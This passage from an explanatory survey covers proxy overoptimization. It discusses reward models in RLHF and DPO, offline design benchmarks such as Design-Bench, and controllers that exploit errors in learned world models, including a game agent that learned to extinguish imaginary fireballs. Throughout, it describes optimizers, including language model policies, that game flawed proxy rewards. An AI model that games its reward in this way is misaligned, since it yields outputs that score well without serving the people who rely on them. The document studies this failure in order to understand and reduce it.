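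Policy size mattered less than the researchers had expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization. The two policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, although the more capable policy might be expected to exploit the proxy sooner. Because only two policy sizes were tested, this is weak evidence about much larger models.

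The team tested the KL penalty, the standard protection against overoptimization, by training a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size with several penalty weights. At any given KL divergence, a penalized policy had a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one but the same gold score. The penalty only made training settle earlier on the same gold curve, so stopping an unpenalized run at that point would have given the same gold score, though with a lower proxy score. In the discussion of leogao's post, the team said that the finding was sensitive to training settings and that they were less confident in it than in their other results.

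KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same proxy score, partly because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The two methods looked much more alike when gold score was plotted against proxy score, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. A safe KL limit for one method is therefore a poor guide to a safe limit for the other.

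### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Many developers now train language models on comparisons directly. The best-known way to do this is direct preference optimization (DPO), which starts from a property of the penalized RLHF objective. If $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ is now the penalty weight, the policy that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

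where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

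Training on this loss involves no separate reward model and no search for high scores, so one might hope that it avoids overoptimization.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that it does not. They trained summarizers with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, using seven penalty weights and three methods: DPO; IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared error that aims for a fixed margin; and SLiC, which uses a hinge loss. They measured how often the models' summaries beat the human-written ones in the dataset, with GPT-4 as the judge.

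For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a weak penalty often did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. The smallest model got worse almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization when trained with IPO. Correcting for summary length changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-n curve, fit about equally well. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls as $d$ increases, but they don't favour either formula.

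These methods have no fixed reward model for a search to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues argue that they overoptimize because the comparisons constrain the policy too little. Suppose the reference policy gives responses A, B and C equal probability. One rater preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody compared C with anything. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability, so a policy that gives each of them 50% has the same loss as one that gives each of them 1% and C 98%. In a toy problem with a single recorded preference, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. As with a separate reward model, the underlying fault is extrapolation, but here it affects the policy directly.

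### A law for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found smooth trends for reward model size but none for dataset size. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived a ceiling on the gain that, when data is the bottleneck, grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons $M$ in the dataset.

To test this, they trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from their gold model. The training data came from 1,000 prompts, each with 300 pairs of responses. They varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, then evaluated every proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses for each. They tried many values of $n$ and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with each proxy.

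With the smallest proxy and exact labels, a curve of the form $a + b\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. It therefore seems safe to conclude that the returns to data diminish very quickly.

The square root is less certain. A curve in $\log M$ explained 99.0%, nearly the same as the square root. When the team drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed about a third of them, $\log M$ did slightly better for the smallest proxy. The square root had a statistically clear advantage only for the two larger proxies with exact labels. The two are hard to distinguish because $\log M$ only doubles from 600 comparisons to 300,000, and a square root is close to a straight line over that range.

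A curve with fixed coefficients describes one reward model trained on one dataset, so no single KL budget is right for every reward model and dataset. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow in proportion to $\log M$. A much smaller budget leaves information in the data unused, and a much larger one risks overoptimization. If every response in the data is relevant to every prompt, their upper and lower bounds for 300,000 comparisons stop rising at about 13.3 and 6.7 nats respectively. This leaves developers a wide range to choose from, and the true share of relevant responses is unknown.

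The experiment also has an advantage over real use, because the team chose the best $n$ using the gold score. The law describes how high the peak is for someone who knows where to stop, so it supplements the earlier curves. The team checked the result with a second method, which reweights sampled responses to imitate RLHF with a KL penalty, but they didn't train any policies or use human preferences.

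### When the more accurate judge gives worse training

Gao and colleagues reported weak evidence that reward models with the same validation loss are equally robust to optimization, whatever their size and training data. If so, developers could predict robustness from a simple test on held-out comparisons. But for direct methods, Rafailov and colleagues found that the accuracy of the reward implied by the policy didn't predict the win rate among models of the same size.

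*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) gives a clearer counterexample. The judges in this study are language models that state which of two stories is better, some after reasoning in writing and others immediately. The gold model, a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes, supplied the training labels for judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. These judges then compared new pairs of stories from a policy throughout its training.

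At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges did on a fixed set of stories. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak score under the gold model. The team rated policies on an Elo scale, which is based on wins and losses. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the answer-only judge peaked at 961. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803, then fell to 501 by training step 460.

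At that step, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge was at 542. That judge agreed with the gold model on only 60% of the fixed comparisons, compared with 83% for the trained judge. The policy trained with the more accurate judge had the higher peak, but it lost that advantage with further optimization. Accuracy on a fixed dataset therefore isn't enough to choose a reward model or to decide how long to train against it.

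The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model was an answer-only judge trained in the same way as the smaller answer-only judges, so shared errors may have favoured them. A limited follow-up with a different learned judge was inconclusive.

### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model makes experiments on this scale affordable, and it isolates the errors that arise when a proxy learns from labels and extrapolates beyond them. But such experiments cannot detect a difference between the labels and what people want. In a summary of the experiment, leogao writes that this difference plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying a good objective. For example, the raters used by Ziegler and colleagues favoured copied sentences, and the summarizers learned to copy. A gold model trained on those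 raters' labels would probably have favoured copying too, so an experiment using it would have counted the copying as an improvement.

Human raters employed by Stiennon and colleagues also saw quality rise and then fall, so this pattern is not an artefact of using a learned model as the truth. In another test, the team picked the best of many summaries using either a reward model or ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, when they selected by ROUGE. But these experiments provide too few data points to show whether human preferences follow the fitted formulas, and the values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from a synthetic experiment apply only to its own gold model.

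A gold model is also learned from data and makes errors outside that data. The one used by Raychev and colleagues agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories, but this doesn't establish that it can judge stories written by a heavily optimized policy. Errors shared by the proxy and the gold model are especially hard to detect, because exploiting them raises both scores. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models may limit how well their setup represents real RLHF, and their riddle may be an example of a shared error. The answer that the proxy scored highest out of 30,000 was about a pothole that lets in water and damages vehicles. The gold model gave it 0.55, more than the 0.48 it gave to "A sponge".

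## Design optimization from a fixed dataset

Gao and colleagues could consult their gold model as often as they liked, but designers of proteins, materials and robots rarely have anything like it. They have to synthesize a protein or build a robot before they can measure its performance, and testing a bad aircraft can be dangerous. *Offline Model-Based Optimization via Policy-Guided Gradient Search* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) notes that laboratory work often needs expensive materials and equipment, which can make repeated testing impractical. Designers can sometimes use a simulator instead, but a faithful one takes a lot of expert work to build. Many do, however, have records of past experiments.

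The simplest way to use such records is to fit a neural network to them by regression, then run the gradient ascent described earlier on the network's output. The search usually starts from the best recorded designs and runs for a fixed number of steps.

Optimizing from a fixed dataset can produce a design better than any on record. *Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with the function $f(x, y) = -x^2 - y^2$. Suppose the records include the points (0, 3) and (3, 0), which both score −9. A model that captures the separate contributions of $x$ and $y$ can combine $x = 0$ from the first point with $y = 0$ from the second and propose (0, 0), which scores 0. Protein brightness may break down in a similar way, into contributions from neighbouring amino acids. A designer therefore usually has to move away from the data to gain anything, but the model's predictions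 become less reliable with distance.

### Early accounts of the failure

In 2019, Brookes, Park and Listgarten illustrated the problem in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design* with a two-peaked function of one variable. They trained one neural network on noisy measurements from half of the range and another on measurements from all of it. The first network's predictions kept rising where the true function drops quickly to zero. The second network made no error as serious.

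They then tested design methods on the fluorescent protein GFP. To score any proposed sequence, they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical regression model, to real brightness measurements and treated its predictions as the truth. The Gaussian process served the same purpose as the gold reward model in the later language model experiments. They trained predictors on 5,000 sequences drawn at random from the dimmest fifth and gave eight search methods equal budgets. Three of the methods maximized predicted brightness with no information about which sequences resembled the data, and all three ended up among sequences where the predictions were unreliable. Some of the others used a generative model of valid designs to keep the search closer to the data.

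Kumar and Levine (2019), in *Model Inversion Networks for Model-Based Optimization*, distinguish the problem of inaccurate predictions outside the training data from the subtler problem of invalid designs. When inputs have many dimensions, most possible inputs may not be valid designs. For example, very few arrangements of pixels form a picture of a digit, and a model's output for the rest is arbitrary. Restricting the search to valid inputs is hard because nobody knows exactly which inputs are valid.

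Kumar and Levine tested this on images of handwritten digits, where the goal was to make the strokes as thick as possible. Directly adjusting the pixels to raise a network's predicted score often filled in pixels outside the digit, producing images that were far from valid characters. Measuring stroke width would not necessarily have revealed the problem, because the score did not include the requirement that the image remain a digit. With fluorescent proteins, measuring brightness does reveal an invalid design, because a sequence that does not fold will not glow.

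### The Design-Bench tasks

Early papers on offline design used different tasks and tests, which made their methods hard to compare. Design-Bench provides eight common tasks:

| Task | What the optimizer designs | Size of a design | Dataset | How a proposal gets its score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF Bind 8 | DNA that binds a given protein | 8 letters | 32,898 | Lookup of a laboratory measurement |
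| TF Bind 10 | DNA that binds a given protein | 10 letters | 50,000 | Lookup of a laboratory measurement |
| NAS | An image classifier's architecture | 64 choices | 1,771 | Training and testing the classifier |
| ChEMBL | A molecule with a given chemical property | 31 symbols | 1,093 | Learned model (random forest) |
| Superconductor | A material that superconducts at high temperature | 86 numbers | 21,263 | Learned model (random forest) |
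| Ant Morphology | The body of a four-legged robot | 60 numbers | 25,009 | Physics simulation |
| D'Kitty Morphology | The body of another four-legged robot | 56 numbers | 25,009 | Physics simulation |
| Hopper Controller | The weights of a robot's control network | 5,126 numbers | 3,200 | Physics simulation |

On most tasks, the benchmark withholds the best designs from the optimizer to leave room for improvement. On Superconductor, the optimizer has access to only 17,010 of the 21,263 materials. Scores run from 0 for the worst design in the full dataset to 1 for the best, so a proposal better than any design in the dataset scores above 1.

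Each method proposes 128 designs. The usual headline result is the true score of the best one, averaged over eight runs.

### How plain gradient ascent performs

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) reports results for plain gradient ascent on seven tasks, as a baseline for a method that trains the model to give suspicious designs low scores. Two of the tasks, GFP and UTR, are not in the final Design-Bench suite, and both use neural networks to score designs. The goal in UTR is to find a 50-letter DNA sequence that helps a cell produce protein.

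| Task | Best design in the data | Best of 128 proposals | Median of 128 proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFP | 0.789 | 0.864 | 0.838 |
| TF Bind 8 | 0.439 | 0.977 | 0.609 |
| UTR | 0.593 | 0.695 | 0.593 |
| Superconductor | 0.399 | 0.518 | 0.476 |
| Ant Morphology | 0.565 | 0.293 | 0.134 |
| D'Kitty Morphology | 0.884 | 0.874 | 0.509 |
| Hopper Controller | 1.000 | 1.035 | 0.092 |

On Ant Morphology, the search made good designs worse. It started from the 128 best designs in the data and took 200 steps, so it would have scored 0.565 with no steps. On Superconductor, even the median proposal beat every design in the data.

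The quality of the final design depends heavily on the number of optimization steps. Trabucco and colleagues tracked the true score during the search and found that plain gradient ascent did well at a hand-picked number of steps but soon got worse with more. The true score rises and falls in a similar way in RLHF. An offline designer has no measurements to show where the peak is.

Neither paper isolates why the method fails on Ant and succeeds on Superconductor, but how the tasks were built offers some clues. In the Design-Bench paper, Trabucco and colleagues describe both robot-body tasks as highly sensitive. Slightly turning only the base of one of D'Kitty's front legs can sharply reduce its score. The recorded bodies are also variations on a working default, so they cover only a small part of the design space.

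The controller probably adds to the difficulty. The same pre-trained network controls every proposed robot. It takes the body's measurements as input, but it was trained only on bodies close to the default, so an unusual body may fail even if it could run with a controller trained for it. A method that keeps the search close to the data reached 0.876, so the Ant data contain enough information for a better result.

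Superconductor designs are scored by a random forest, which predicts by averaging values from its training examples. Even a nonsensical chemical formula therefore receives a temperature within the range of real materials. This penalizes bad designs less than a robot simulation does, where a nonsensical robot can fall over. Part of the success on this task may come from the scorer and not from better materials.

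Gradient ascent can succeed even when the scorer is not a learned model. Its largest gain was on TF Bind 8, where the scores are real measurements. On ChEMBL, where a random forest predicts the scores, it averaged 0.307, compared with 0.605 for the best molecule in the data.

### Weaknesses of the benchmarks

Kim and colleagues warn that synthetic test functions, which have known formulas, are often simple and smooth. Real design problems can be much rougher. For example, changing one amino acid can abruptly change a protein's properties. Success on synthetic functions may therefore not carry over to practical problems.

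Even tasks built from real data can be easy. The dataset for TF Bind 8 contains half of all possible eight-letter sequences, so the search hardly has to extrapolate, and all ten methods in the Design-Bench comparison beat the best design in the dataset by a wide margin. On GFP, eight of the ten methods compared in 2021 scored either 0.864 or 0.865, too close to show which of them is best.

When the scorer is itself learned, an optimizer may exploit its errors too. In the Design-Bench paper, Trabucco and colleagues acknowledge that such scorers may not always be accurate, but think this is worth accepting to avoid physical experiments. They also point out that the scorers learn from more data than the optimizer receives, which should make them more reliable. The Superconductor scorer's ranking of held-out materials had a correlation of about 0.92 with the true ranking, compared with 0.71 for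 the ChEMBL scorer.

These checks use designs from the original datasets, so they provide little assurance about designs that an optimizer has moved away from that data. The optimizer's model and the scorer also learn from overlapping data and may share errors, as a proxy and a gold reward model can. Surana and colleagues found that a new random seed for the GFP scorer can change which method comes first, which suggests that this is a practical concern.

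The headline measure, the score of the best of 128 proposals, also favours methods with erratic results. Finding that best proposal requires 128 measurements of the true objective, which a strictly offline designer cannot make. On Hopper, the best proposal from gradient ascent scored slightly above the data on average, while the median was close to zero. CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that also used a learned model, had the highest headline score on Ant in the Design-Bench comparison, at 1.214, but its median was −0.045. Trabucco and colleagues defend the measure because people often test a batch of designs and use the winner. That is reasonable for a laboratory that can run 128 tests, but the median is more useful for someone who can build only one robot.

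### When a fixed dataset is enough

One might hope that a sufficiently accurate model would solve the problem. The standard notion of accuracy in learning theory is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learnability, which roughly requires that a reasonable number of random samples will, with high probability, yield a model with a small average error on inputs from the same source.

A model can have a small average error and still fail to identify the best designs. Suppose one design in a million is excellent and the rest are worthless. A model that predicts every design is worthless has a tiny average error, but it cannot help find the excellent ones.

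That example would be hard even if the optimizer could query the true function. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews stronger results by Balkanski and colleagues about problems that are easy with such queries. One is *maximum coverage*, such as choosing sites for a fixed number of clinics to reach as many people as possible. With queries, adding the most useful site at each step guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage. Researchers can also learn accurate models of coverage from samples. Yet for any algorithm that relies on a feasible number of samples, the fraction of the best coverage it can guarantee shrinks towards zero as the problem grows.

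A similar result holds for minimizing convex functions, which have no misleading local minima. For some learnable families with values between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum from a feasible number of samples. In these families, the best solution depends on a hidden grouping of the variables. The samples are enough to predict almost every value but rarely reveal the part of the grouping that determines the optimum.

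Qian and colleagues propose a condition that depends on the search algorithm. The model must be accurate at every design $x$ that the algorithm evaluates while it optimizes the model:

$$(1-\beta)\,f(x) \le \hat f(x) \le (1+\beta)\,f(x).$$

Here $\beta$ is the largest relative error. The condition covers every design the algorithm considers, including those it rejects, but the model may be badly wrong on all other designs.

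They prove that this is enough for the step-by-step method in the clinic example. Choosing ten sites using exact values guarantees at least 65% of the best coverage. Their formula lowers this guarantee to 59% with errors of up to 1% along the path, and to 30% with errors of up to 10%. They prove a similar result for a local search that adds or removes one item at a time. Gradient descent on convex functions requires the model's gradients, but not its values, to be accurate along the path. The straight line fitted earlier to $4x - x^2$ does not meet this requirement, because its slope is always 3 while the true slope at $x = 4$ is −4.

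This explains where accuracy matters but not how to achieve it. The path depends on the learned model and often leaves the region covered by the data, so a designer generally can't check the condition in advance. Qian and colleagues use the idea to motivate training on sequences of gradually improving designs. Their method had the best average rank among 25 methods on five Design-Bench tasks.

### Ranking designs instead of predicting their values

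Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, argue that regression optimizes the wrong objective. Suppose three designs have true values of 1, 2 and 3. A model that predicts 11, 12 and 13 has an average squared error of 100 but picks the best design. If another model predicts 1, 2.6 and 2.4, its average squared error is 0.24, but it picks the second-best design.

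They define a model's ranking error as the probability that it fails to score a random near-optimal design above a random worse one. If the true values of the two groups differ by at least $\gamma$, then

$$\text{ranking error} \le \frac{4}{\gamma^2}\,\big(R_{\text{near}} + R_{\text{rest}}\big),$$

where $R_{\text{near}}$ and $R_{\text{rest}}$ are the average squared errors in each group. If both are 0.01 and the gap is 1, the ranking error is at most 8%. If the gap is 0.1, the bound is 800%, which is no guarantee at all. Training directly on rankings gives a bound without the factor $1/\gamma^2$, so it can be much tighter when good and mediocre designs have similar values.

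This is a good argument for ranking, but it doesn't prove that ranking always works better. Both results are upper bounds, and a method with a looser bound may still perform well. The ranking bound also includes a term for the mismatch between the training data and the near-optimal designs. The final regression bound has no such term, even though regression faces the same mismatch.

Another difficulty is that the ranking error is itself an average. A model could order 99.9% of random pairs correctly and still score one terrible design above all others, and an optimizer may well find that design. For example, reward models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, a ranking loss of the kind that Lyu and colleagues analyse, are still vulnerable to overoptimization.

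Lyu and colleagues also developed a training method that mostly compares designs from the top 20% of the data with designs from the rest. It scored 0.941 on Ant, compared with 0.293 for plain gradient ascent, and 0.506 on Superconductor, compared with 0.518. These scores come from separate papers with different training details, so ranking may not account for the whole gain on Ant. The lack of gain on Superconductor suggests either that regression was already adequate there or that the scorer can't measure further improvement.

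Lyu and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. They tested this on the Branin function, a smooth two-dimensional test function with three equally good optima, by training models on only the worst 60% of the sampled points. Their method recovered all three optima, while regression produced too flat a surface and almost entirely missed the region around one of them. But both models' ranking errors grew as the test included points further from the data. Lyu and colleagues conclude that no offline method can avoid overoptimistic extrapolation when the best designs are too far from the data. Their bound doesn't prove this, since an upper limit on the error can grow without the error itself growing. However, the impossibility results for coverage and convex functions show that some datasets are insufficient for any method.

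## Policies that exploit learned dynamics models

A surrogate model makes one prediction for each protein or robot body. A controller's value depends on a long sequence of events, and a learned simulator has to predict every step of it. The usual one-step dynamics model takes the current state $s_t$, such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints, and an action $a_t$. It predicts how the state will change over the next fraction of a second:

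$$\hat s_{t+1} = \hat s_t + f_\theta(\hat s_t, a_t).$$

In a longer simulation, the policy chooses an action, the model predicts the next state, and that predicted state becomes the input for the next step. A reward function scores each state, and the sum of the scores is the policy's predicted return. In many of these experiments the researchers know the reward function exactly, so all the uncertainty is in the predicted states.

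### How small errors grow

Suppose that each prediction is wrong by at most $\epsilon$, and that one step of the model moves any two states at most $L$ times as far apart as they were. For a fixed sequence of actions, the error after $H$ steps is then at most

$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \epsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}.$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, credits this kind of growth formula to work by Asadi and colleagues in 2018. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the limits are:

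| $L$ | After 10 steps | After 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.6 |

Experiments show the same dependence on stability. Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, trained networks to imitate simple linear systems whose stability they could adjust. In stable systems, the prediction error soon levelled off. It rose steeply as the systems approached instability, and in unstable ones it grew too fast to plot. Extra noise made predictions worse but did not make the error grow faster. In many simulated applications the error also levelled off eventually, but usually only after the predictions had become useless for control.

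These tests used given sequences of actions, so no optimizer was searching for a high predicted return. Compounding errors alone make predictions inaccurate, but they can push the predicted return up or down. Exploitation requires something that selects actions for which the errors push it up.

### Why training favours the errors

Policy training repeatedly makes small changes to the policy that raise its predicted return. Where the recorded data are dense, predictions are roughly right, so a change that raises the predicted return usually raises the actual return too. Where data are scarce, some predictions are too optimistic, and the policy can raise its predicted return by moving toward the states where those errors occur. The policy avoids states where predictions are too pessimistic, so those errors have little effect on its predicted return. Kurutach, Clavera and colleagues (2018),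 in *Model-Ensemble Trust-Region Policy Optimization*, point out that regularization and cross-validation don't solve this problem, because they help only with states like those in the data.

A single false transition can greatly raise a plan's predicted value, because every later prediction builds on it. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a robot arm whose learned model predicted that a cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. A better search could not have fixed this, because the rest of the plan assumed that the arm was holding the cube. The researchers ran the planner, added its failures to the training data, and retrained both the model and the planner. On the harder version of the task, success rose from 83.4% to 88.6% with this model and from 66.6% to 84.8% with another, but this repair requires collecting new data.

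A standard bound separates the model's fit from the policy's drift. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give it in this form:

$$|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)| \le \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_{\hat M}} + 2\sqrt{\epsilon_\pi}\right).$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward per step, and the discount factor $\gamma$ sets how quickly future rewards lose weight. The term $\epsilon_{\hat M}$ is the model's average error on the dataset, and $\epsilon_\pi$ is an upper bound on the KL divergence between the new policy and the policy that produced the data. Collecting more data with that same data-producing policy can reduce only $\epsilon_{\hat M}$.

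The bound is very loose. If the model fits the data perfectly, rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and the policy divergence is just 0.01 nats, the bound still allows an error of 25, although no policy's return can exceed 10. The bound explains why distance from the data and long horizons are both dangerous, but designers can't use it to determine how far from the data a policy can safely go.

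*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) obtains a sharper result by asking whether the simulator and the real world rank policies in the same order. Over the full range of policies, there is no middle ground. Unless the simulator ranks all policies exactly as reality does, or gives them all the same value, it reverses the order of some pair. The two policies may differ only trivially, so the paper also works out when large reversals are impossible. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. No pair is reversed by more than $\varepsilon$ under both models if the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

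$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

For $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 1\%$, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Making the model a hundred times more accurate extends the horizon to 101 steps, only about nine times as long.

### Model bias in PILCO

In the 1990s, control researchers called this weakness *model bias*, meaning the assumption that a learned model resembles the real environment closely enough to plan with. In *PILCO*, Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011) explain that many different functions fit a small set of observations equally well. If a planner picks one of them, that function's predictions away from the data are essentially arbitrary, but nothing marks them as unreliable.

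PILCO instead uses a Gaussian process, which gives a probability distribution for the next state that widens where there are few observations. PILCO carries this uncertainty forward from step to step and chooses the policy with the lowest average cost over the predicted distributions. The cost of being at distance $d$ from the target is $1 - e^{-d^2/\sigma_c^2}$, where $\sigma_c$ sets the width of the target zone. Uncertainty therefore raises the average cost of a prediction centred on the target. In one dimension, the average cost of such a prediction is 0 if it is certain, 0.42 if its standard deviation is $\sigma_c$, and 0.67 if its standard deviation is $2\sigma_c$.

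Deisenroth and Rasmussen tested PILCO on a real cart with a hanging pendulum. The controller learned to swing the pendulum up and balance it from 17.5 seconds of experience, at least ten times less than earlier methods had needed to learn the task from scratch. In a simulated version, learning failed when they kept the Gaussian process's mean predictions but discarded its uncertainty. The initial data contained no states near the target, so the planner relied on essentially useless extrapolations.

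This comparison is good evidence that overconfidence does harm, but weaker evidence for exploitation, because uninformative predictions can make a controller fail even if it finds none that are too favourable.

### The learned fireball game

To build the controller that dodged imaginary fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) recorded 10,000 games played with random actions and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the distribution of the next frame's numbers and whether the player would die. An evolutionary search then adjusted the small controller's 1,088 parameters to maximize survival time inside this learned imitation, where each game lasted at most 2,100 steps. The task counted as solved if the controller survived an average of 750 steps in the real game.

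A *temperature* setting controlled how randomly the imitation chose among its predicted futures. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in 100 real games:

| Temperature | Average score in the imitation | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

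The clearest exploitation came from the policies that extinguished fireballs in early experiments, because the effect depended on how the controller moved. The gap was largest at a temperature of 0.10, but there the monsters in the imitation never fired, whatever the controller did, so nearly any policy would have scored well, even without training. Ha and Schmidhuber note that the controller could also read the predictive network's hidden state, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This access made it easier to find movements that disrupted the simulation.

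Raising the temperature made such exploits less reliable. At 1.15, the learned model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in training. Its real-game score also beat the best on the public leaderboard, 820. At 1.30, the learned model was so difficult that the controller learned less effectively. Researchers needed scores from the real game to identify 1.15 as the best setting. Someone with only the recordings would have faced the same problem as a protein designer deciding when to stop gradient ascent.

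### Training against several models

Kurutach and colleagues trained policies for six simulated robots, alternating between training the policy in a learned model and collecting data in the full simulation, which stood in for reality. When they used a single learned model for a swimming robot, the policy's predicted performance rose by the end of each round of policy training, while its performance in the full simulation fell. They called this "policy overoptimization", four years before Gao and colleagues measured the equivalent in language models.

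As a remedy, they trained an ensemble of models on the same data, varying only the initial weights and the order of the examples. At every simulated step, the program picked one of the models at random to predict the next state, so a policy couldn't rely for long on a mistake that only one model made. After every five updates, the program also checked what share of the models predicted an improvement. If the share stayed below 70% for long, it stopped training and collected new data.

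Performance improved as the ensemble grew from one model to 5, 10 and 20, especially for the more complex robots. The full method performed as well as methods that learn without a dynamics model, using about a hundredth of the data. Choosing a model at random for each step was the most robust way to use the ensemble across tasks. On a running robot called HalfCheetah, using the mean or median prediction did not prevent overfitting. Averaging in effect produces one new model, which the policy can also learn to exploit.

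An ensemble can't reveal an error that all its members share, and the method also needed fresh data after every round. In offline reinforcement learning, where the data is fixed, later methods such as MOPO and MOReL penalize the policy for entering uncertain states. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that robot policies trained inside generative video-like simulators can still learn to exploit the simulators' biases, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) concludes that the known remedies for compounding error reduce it but don't eliminate it.

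### Objective mismatch

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* that a more accurate dynamics model often does not give a better controller. They use *objective mismatch* for the gap between the goal of model training, which is to maximize the probability assigned to the next states in the data, and the goal of the controller, which is to maximize reward. The model's training does not account for which predictions the controller will need.

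"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" compared prediction accuracy with control performance for 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of HalfCheetah. When accuracy was measured on data from expert controllers, controllers using more accurate models tended to earn higher rewards. On data spread across the whole range of states, there was no clear relationship. Accuracy does not help in states that the controller never visits, and a model that is accurate overall can still be wrong about a few states that decide the outcome.

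To show how far reward and prediction accuracy can diverge, the team took a cart-pole model that gave a reward of 176, close to the maximum of about 180. They searched for changes to its last layer, which held about 1% of its parameters, that would lower the reward without reducing prediction accuracy on validation data. The reward fell to 98, while accuracy slightly improved. A small shift in one part of the planned movement was enough to cause the drop. Because the team deliberately searched for a harmful model, the experiment shows that such models exist near good ones and that validation accuracy can't be used to distinguish them. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces them.

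The team also tried giving more weight to data near the best trajectory. This helped with small datasets, but it requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. When the data was too close to that trajectory, the controller could not recover from small deviations. Wei and colleagues surveyed 46 papers and found that the most common approach was to train models to predict the value of a situation correctly, even if they get irrelevant details of the next state wrong.

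### Three links in RLHF

*The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) applies objective mismatch, a concept it explicitly borrows from the control literature, to language models. A control setup has a dynamics model and a policy, and the environment supplies the true reward. RLHF has a reward model, a policy and a set of evaluations, and each can be mismatched with the other two.

When a policy is trained against a reward model, the risk is the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Lambert and Calandra add that developers often treat rising reward as proof of progress and use extra computing power to look for training runs in which it rises steadily. That search selects for high reward, whether or not the responses are better.

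Developers usually judge a reward model by its agreement with held-out human comparisons, which often reaches only 60% to 75%. This agreement is weak evidence that the model rewards what users of the finished system need. A later example is the experiment by Raychev and colleagues, in which more accurate judges usually produced worse policies.

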